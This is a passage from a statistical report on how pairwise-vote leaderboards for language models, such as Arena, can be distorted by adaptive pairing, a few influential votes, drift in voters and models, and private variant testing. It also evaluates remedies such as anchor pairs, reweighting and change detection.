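Adaptive pairing may preserve score differences that arose by luck. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) reports that the original ACJ system started with four rounds of Swiss-style pairing. If all the pieces of work are equally good, about one in 16 will win all four rounds by luck, and about one in 16 will lose all four. Later rounds mostly pair pieces with similar scores, so lucky winners seldom meet unlucky losers, and the system gathers little evidence to correct the false gap between their scores. In the system's first large trial, 28 judges made 3,416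 comparisons of 357 portfolios, which is about 19 per portfolio and less than 6% of the possible pairs.

Real essays gave a similar result. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) reports a reliability of 0.97 for an adaptive study of English essays. When judges compared every pair in a subset of the essays, the figure fell to 0.82. A separate non-adaptive study had a reliability of 0.70. Adaptive pairing may therefore have brought some real improvement, but the non-adaptive scores agreed slightly better with the examiner's marks.

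The method's developers accepted the criticism. Kimbell, whose university project created the method, describes how the software company built a solution into a modified algorithm. The company acknowledges the finding in its RM Compare guide, *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, and reassures users, but this is weak evidence because the company sells the software.

Unlike the A–B–C reversal, this inflation should disappear with enough votes if each pair's chance of selection stays fixed. It matters most for small evaluations with many items. An evaluator can test for it by running the same pairing rule with coin tosses in place of votes and measuring the resulting reliability.

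### How few votes can change first place

Votes on rarely shown pairs can have a large effect on how the top models rank. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leading model. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores to confirm that the leader changed. The table shows some of their results for human votes.

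| Dataset | Votes removed | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

These numbers are upper limits because the search can miss smaller sets. Oyarhoseini and colleagues' search needed five removals on the same Chatbot Arena votes and 179 on Webdev Arena.

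Removing two votes from the Chatbot Arena data moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first. Both votes were upsets, in which it lost to Vicuna-13b, in 43rd place, and to a model in 45th place. A loss to a weak model lowers a score more than a loss to a close rival because it is less probable under the Bradley–Terry model.

Like the vote reversals described earlier, this result mostly reflects how close the two leaders were. The dataset averages about 1,800 votes per model, and removing two upset losses from a model with that many votes raises its score by about one Elo point. GPT-4-1106-preview had more votes than any other model, so the lead it overturned was probably even smaller. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games similarly changed the top-ranked team.

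The ranking on MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions, was much harder to change. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert raters and better questions explain this. Changing the leader still required removing 1.67% of the votes when an AI judge replaced the experts, so the raters can't be the whole explanation. MT-bench also compares only six models, so the gaps between them can be wider.

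Adaptive sampling followed by inverse-probability weighting makes a ranking easier to overturn by reversing votes. In the A–B–C example with 10,000 votes, someone would have to reverse about 100 well-chosen votes to overturn B's lead under uniform sampling. With weighting and sampling shares of 96%, 2% and 2%, reversing about 12 B–C votes would be enough.

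## When the raters change over time

The people who vote on a public leaderboard in its third year may differ from those who voted in its first. They may speak other languages, ask harder questions or expect better answers. This drift can make a ranking wrong even if everyone votes carefully and the Bradley–Terry model fits each day's votes perfectly.

### Mixed voters and changing voters

Voters with different preferences don't undermine the comparison of a single pair as long as the mix of voters stays the same. Suppose group 1 prefers A to B in 60% of votes and group 2 does in 42%. If 60% of the votes come from group 1, A wins 52.8% overall. At c = 0.001, the T2 stopping rule settles the comparison after about 4,400 votes if each person votes once.

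Then group 1's share of the votes falls to 40%. B now leads with 50.8%, although nobody in either group has changed their mind. The order reverses once group 1's share drops below 44%.

A design that has stopped can't detect the change because it collects no new votes. If a site keeps voting open and pools all its votes, it needs about 15,400 more before B moves ahead, because the old votes left A about 123 votes above an even split and each new vote reduces that surplus by only 0.008 on average. Establishing B's lead by the T2 standard takes about 85,000 more votes with pooling, compared with 54,000 if the site discards the old votes and starts again.

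Some changes in the raters do not show up in pairwise votes. If a site's users shifted from one of Haghtalab and colleagues' two populations to the other, the models' scores would stay the same, but 40% of users might now dislike all of the top three.

### Why adaptive sampling makes drift worse

Under uniform sampling, every pair gets the same mix of early and late voters. An adaptive design spreads its early votes over all pairs and sends its late votes to the close ones. The mix of voters then differs between pairs, and the Bradley–Terry fit can't separate a change in voters from a difference between models.

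In the earlier three-model example, A leads B by 17 Elo points and B leads C by 87. Suppose new voters arrive who rate A 122 points lower but agree with the old voters about B and C. They would rank B first, C second and A third, 17 points behind C.

If nearly all the later votes compare A with B, they show that A has fallen relative to B, but not whether A got worse or B got better. Once these votes far outnumber the early ones, the maximum-likelihood fit splits the change between the two models. B's lead over C grows from 87 points to about 150, and A stays about 45 points above C. If the later votes were spread evenly over all three pairs, A would drop below C.

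Random draws correct this only slowly. If each pair had 1,000 votes before the change and the design picks 10% of its pairs at random, it takes about another 30,000 votes overall for the random draws to add 1,000 on A–C. Voting will probably have ended by then, because the 1,000 early votes on A–C already give about 43 units of evidence for A, and T2 requires 6.9.

Inverse-probability weighting keeps the choice of pairs from distorting the scores in this way, but the weighted scores describe the average voter over the whole period rather than the average voter now.

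### Where the optimality proof fails

All of Chen and colleagues' guarantees are for one fixed set of scores θ. Their limit on ranking errors depends on the likelihood ratio of a wrong set of scores to the true one. They show that the chance of this ratio being at least e^A when voting stops is at most e^(−A), because each vote multiplies the ratio by a factor that averages exactly 1 if the votes follow the true scores.

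This step fails when the voters change. In the two-group example, A's true win rate among current voters is 49.2%, and the wrong value is 52.8%. A vote for A multiplies the ratio by 1.073 and a vote for B multiplies it by 0.929. These factors average 1 among current voters but 1.0052 among the earlier ones. Over 1,000 early votes, the average ratio grows more than 170-fold in favour of the wrong value. The stopping threshold therefore no longer limits the chance of being wrong about what current voters prefer.

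The choice of pairs loses its justification too, because the fitted scores no longer approach a single true θ. They mix old and new preferences in proportions that depend on when each pair got its votes. The lower bound on the number of votes, |log c|/D(θ), also has no single value if θ changes during voting.

Anytime-valid betting tests still control errors under drift, but they show only that A was ahead at some point, not that it still is.

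### Evidence from Arena's votes

Arena's data contain groups with different preferences and a changing mix of those groups, as in the two-group example. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian grew from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and fell back to 6.2% by January 2025.

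Speakers of different languages seem to rank the models differently. Moondra and colleagues used about 89,000 decisive votes on 52 models to fit a separate ranking for each language family. In these rankings, the top five models overall were on average 5 to 14 places away from their overall positions. Grok-4, which was third overall, came last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages such as Arabic and Hausa.

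Some of these differences are probably noise, because Moondra and colleagues included groups with as few as 50 votes, which is too few to put 52 models in order. Their evidence is also weaker for tasks and dates than for languages. Rankings for single tasks predicted individual votes about as poorly as the overall ranking did. They also grouped votes by hour as a baseline, and the scores spread out much less than when they grouped votes by language.

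In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, the estimated order of five models changed as prompts got longer, and the uncertainty grew. A leaderboard could therefore change just because its users start writing longer prompts.

The most direct evidence of drift comes from votes on fixed model versions. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million such votes, cast on Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, and across those pairs it went from 15.5% to 23.3%.

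The same voters became harsher over time, so the change wasn't only in who voted. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023 had been. Controlling for the language, difficulty and subject of the prompts barely changed the result.

Preferences between models were steadier. The stronger model's share of decisive votes fell during 2023 and showed no trend in 2024. From December 2023 onwards, it stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below its May 2023 level, although the early months had few votes and few models. A drop from 71% to 66%, for example, would shrink a gap of about 156 Elo points to 115.

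A steady average doesn't show that close pairs kept their order. The 95% confidence interval for its change during 2024 runs from −1.9 to 1.9 percentage points. By comparison, a 7-point Elo lead, like the one at the top of Arena's November leaderboard, corresponds to a win rate only 1 percentage point above a tie. The average also leaves out pairs less than 20 Elo points apart, and a rise in one pair can cancel a fall in another.

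Ranking takes more votes when voters become harsher, even if their preferences stay the same. In 2024, the share of decisive votes fell by 1.96 percentage points a month. At that rate, the share would fall from 70% to 56% in about seven months, and an evaluator would then need 25% more votes to get the same number of decisive ones.

An adaptive design shows people mostly strong models, which might make them harder to please. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that voters who had just seen a strong model weren't harsher in their next vote, but their data can't rule out a slower effect.

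### Retired models and the dispute over sampling

A leaderboard's operator decides which models get votes from new users. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues criticise Arena for making these decisions unevenly. Several of them work at Cohere, which submits models to Arena. They found that a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, exceeded 3.3%. Of 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

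Retiring a model can distort a ranking if the questions change afterwards. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. The first 1,000 comparisons were mostly on the first task, and the next 1,000 shifted towards the second. When D retired halfway through, the final ranking of the four models was completely different from the ranking when D took part throughout.

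The simulation shows that retirement can change a ranking, but not how often this happens on Arena, where users' questions probably change less sharply. Singh and colleagues treat the ranking without retirement as the true one, although that ranking also averages old and new questions.

The same problem can arise without any change in questions. Suppose model A is removed before model C is added, so both have been compared with B but never with each other. Early voters prefer B to A 55% of the time, and later voters prefer C to B 55% of the time. The fit puts C 70 points above A. But if only voters' opinion of B fell, voters in both periods might consider A and C equally good.

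In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the site's operators, then called LMArena, promised to mark retired models clearly. They said they deliberately show the best models more often to improve users' experience. They also disputed several of the paper's figures. For example, they put the share of open models at 40.9% and said the paper's figure was 8.8% because it left out open-weight models such as Llama. They didn't respond to the argument that retiring models distorts the ranking when questions change.

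### New versions and new entrants

Drift can also come from the models. A company can update a model without changing its name, and the leaderboard then pools votes on two different systems. If a model with 20,000 votes improves by 30 points, its pooled score rises by only about 6 points over the next 5,000 votes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu excluded 23 of the 129 names in their data because the model behind the name could change.

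*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) measured how chatbots' ratings of the same items drifted from day to day. The average drift in ratings of presidential actions was only 0.06 to 0.14 points larger over 25 days than over one day. But the drift for Mistral's chatbot reached 1.0 point because the system behind it changed. Regular checks can therefore catch some updates that a company doesn't announce.

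The version of a model that people vote on may also differ from the one they can use. Willison (2025) quotes Arena as saying that the Llama 4 Maverick on its site was a version Meta had customised to win human votes. Arena then added the publicly released version as a separate entry.

New models can start with scores that are too high. If a company tests many variants privately and releases the one with the best score, that score probably includes some luck. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. They also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069.

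LMArena replied that the two scores agree within their margins of error. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the effect disappears as new votes arrive. If the site pools old and new votes, another 3,000 would halve the effect to between 5 and 6 points, which is still most of the 7-point gap between first and second place on the November leaderboard. An adaptive design that stops early would keep more of the effect.

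An evaluator can save some votes on a new version by using a prior centred on the old version's score, with a standard deviation equal to the typical change between versions. If the typical change is 50 Elo points, the prior is worth only about 48 votes. If it is 10 points, the prior is worth about 1,200 votes, but it can also bias the new score more. With the 10-point prior, a new version that is really 60 points better will still be scored about 33 points too low after 1,000 votes.

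The old version's score is a reasonable prior for the new version's score only if the evaluator has measured how much earlier updates changed the scores. The old version also has to keep getting votes, so that its score reflects current voters. This prior doesn't help decide whether the new version beats the old one, because it is centred on the old score and so favours neither.

### Keeping pairs and voters comparable

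**Randomised time blocks** keep the choice of pairs from getting mixed up with time. The evaluator divides voting into blocks, such as weeks, and reserves part of each block for pairs drawn uniformly at random. Every pair then gets votes from the same pool of people, and the evaluator can compare scores across blocks. The table shows the loss in efficiency for the three-model example with gaps of 0.1 and 0.5, assuming no drift.

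| Share of each block reserved for random pairs | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| None | about 5,700 |
| 20% | about 6,300 |
| 50% | about 7,500 |
| All | about 11,050 |

Reserving a fifth of the votes preserves most of the saving from adaptive sampling. A larger share reveals changes sooner.

An **anchor pair** is a pair of unchanged models that the evaluator shows to voters throughout. If one model's win rate against the other changes, the voters or their questions must have changed. Detecting a shift from 52.8% to 49.2% with 80% probability, at the 5% significance level, takes about 3,000 votes on the pair before the change and 3,000 after it. Detecting a shift of 10 percentage points takes only about 400 votes in each period.

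Huang and colleagues report that Arena set Mixtral-8x7B's score at 1,114 points. Fixing one model's score gives the scale a reference point, but the other scores could still drift relative to it.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu used unchanged models to correct for the rise in "both are bad" votes. For each of 18 models, they used pairs that didn't include that model to estimate the monthly change, then subtracted it. This reduced the average upward trend from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month.

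This correction works because all the models shared most of the drift. A Bradley–Terry ranking depends only on the differences between scores, so a shared change can't alter it. Drift can alter the ranking only when it affects some models more than others, and an anchor pair that doesn't include those models may not reveal it. Anchor pairs are therefore better for detecting drift than for correcting a ranking.

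Anchors also can't show whether the voters or the questions changed, because unchanged models still get new prompts. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest using fixed prompts and answers as a stricter check. On a site where users write their own prompts, that would require a separate set of comparisons.

**Quotas and reweighting** keep the mix of voters fixed. In the two-group example, suppose the evaluator wants 60% of the votes to come from group 1, but that group now supplies only 40%. A quota discards surplus votes from group 2. Reweighting keeps all the votes but multiplies each group 1 vote by 1.5 and each group 2 vote by two-thirds.

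| Group 1's share of arriving votes | Votes needed with a quota | Votes needed with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 4,400 | about 4,400 |
| 40% | about 6,600 | about 5,100 |
| 10% | about 26,400 | about 16,600 |

Reweighting takes fewer resources, but both methods need many more when one group almost disappears. They also require the evaluator to know each voter's group. A site can detect the language of a prompt but not a voter's preference for short answers. Neither method can correct for people who change their minds. Someone also has to decide which mix of voters the ranking should represent.

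### Updating, reopening and expiry

An evaluator can let the scores change instead of keeping the voters the same, most simply by counting only recent votes. In the two-group example, a site that counts only the latest 4,400 votes would put B ahead about 3,400 votes after the change, compared with 15,400 if it counts every vote. However, 4,400 votes are far too few to confirm B's lead of 50.8% to 49.2%.

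A more refined model treats each gap as a random walk that moves up or down a little between votes. This gives older votes less weight but doesn't discard them at a fixed age. Drift also limits precision in this model. If a gap typically moves by 10 Elo points in the time it takes to collect 10,000 votes on the pair, the standard error never falls below about 6 points, however long voting continues. At c = 0.001, which requires a lead of about 3.7 standard errors, the evaluator can't reliably settle gaps smaller than about 22 points.

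Change detection leaves a settled pair closed until new votes contradict the result. The site keeps collecting a few votes on the pair and adds up the evidence for a change, resetting the total to zero whenever it turns negative. The site reopens the pair when the total reaches a threshold.

With a threshold of 6.9, a detector designed for a shift from 52.8% to 49.2% raises the alarm after about 2,300 votes on average. If nothing has changed, it gives a false alarm about once every 380,000 votes. These figures count only votes on the monitored pair, so if that pair gets 1% of the site's votes, the alarm comes after about 230,000 votes site-wide.

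| How the site treats votes on A and B | Change becomes visible after | B's lead settled after |
|---|---|---|
| Stops and never reopens the pair | never | never |
| Pools all votes | about 15,400 votes | about 85,000 votes |
| Counts only the latest 4,400 | about 3,400 votes | not reliably |
| Detects the change and starts again | about 2,300 votes | about 56,000 votes |

At c = 0.001, it is worth collecting at most 500 votes to settle B's lead. Settling it would take far more, so the evaluator should usually publish the two models as unresolved after an alarm.

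Dueling bandit algorithms repeatedly choose two options to compare and are designed to avoid showing poor ones. Some have guarantees that hold when preferences change, typically provided that either the number of changes or their total size is limited. With K options, T votes and S changes, the best algorithms have a total loss that grows roughly in proportion to √(SKT), so the average loss per vote goes to zero only if changes become rare relative to the number of votes.

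These guarantees apply to the quality of the options shown during the run, not to the correctness of a published ranking. The algorithms also have no stopping rule like T2. There seems to be no proof that an adaptive ranking design can stop at a near-optimal time while its voters keep changing.

An evaluator who wants to stop anyway can give the ranking an expiry date. A's original lead of 52.8% to 47.2% equals about 19.5 Elo points. If that lead typically moves by 10 points in either direction each quarter, the chance that B is ahead is about 3% after one quarter and 16% after a year. Collecting 4,400 new votes every quarter would take 17,600 votes a year for this one pair. If the evaluator instead used the previous quarter's result as a prior, with enough added uncertainty to allow for the drift, each renewal would need about 3,500 votes.
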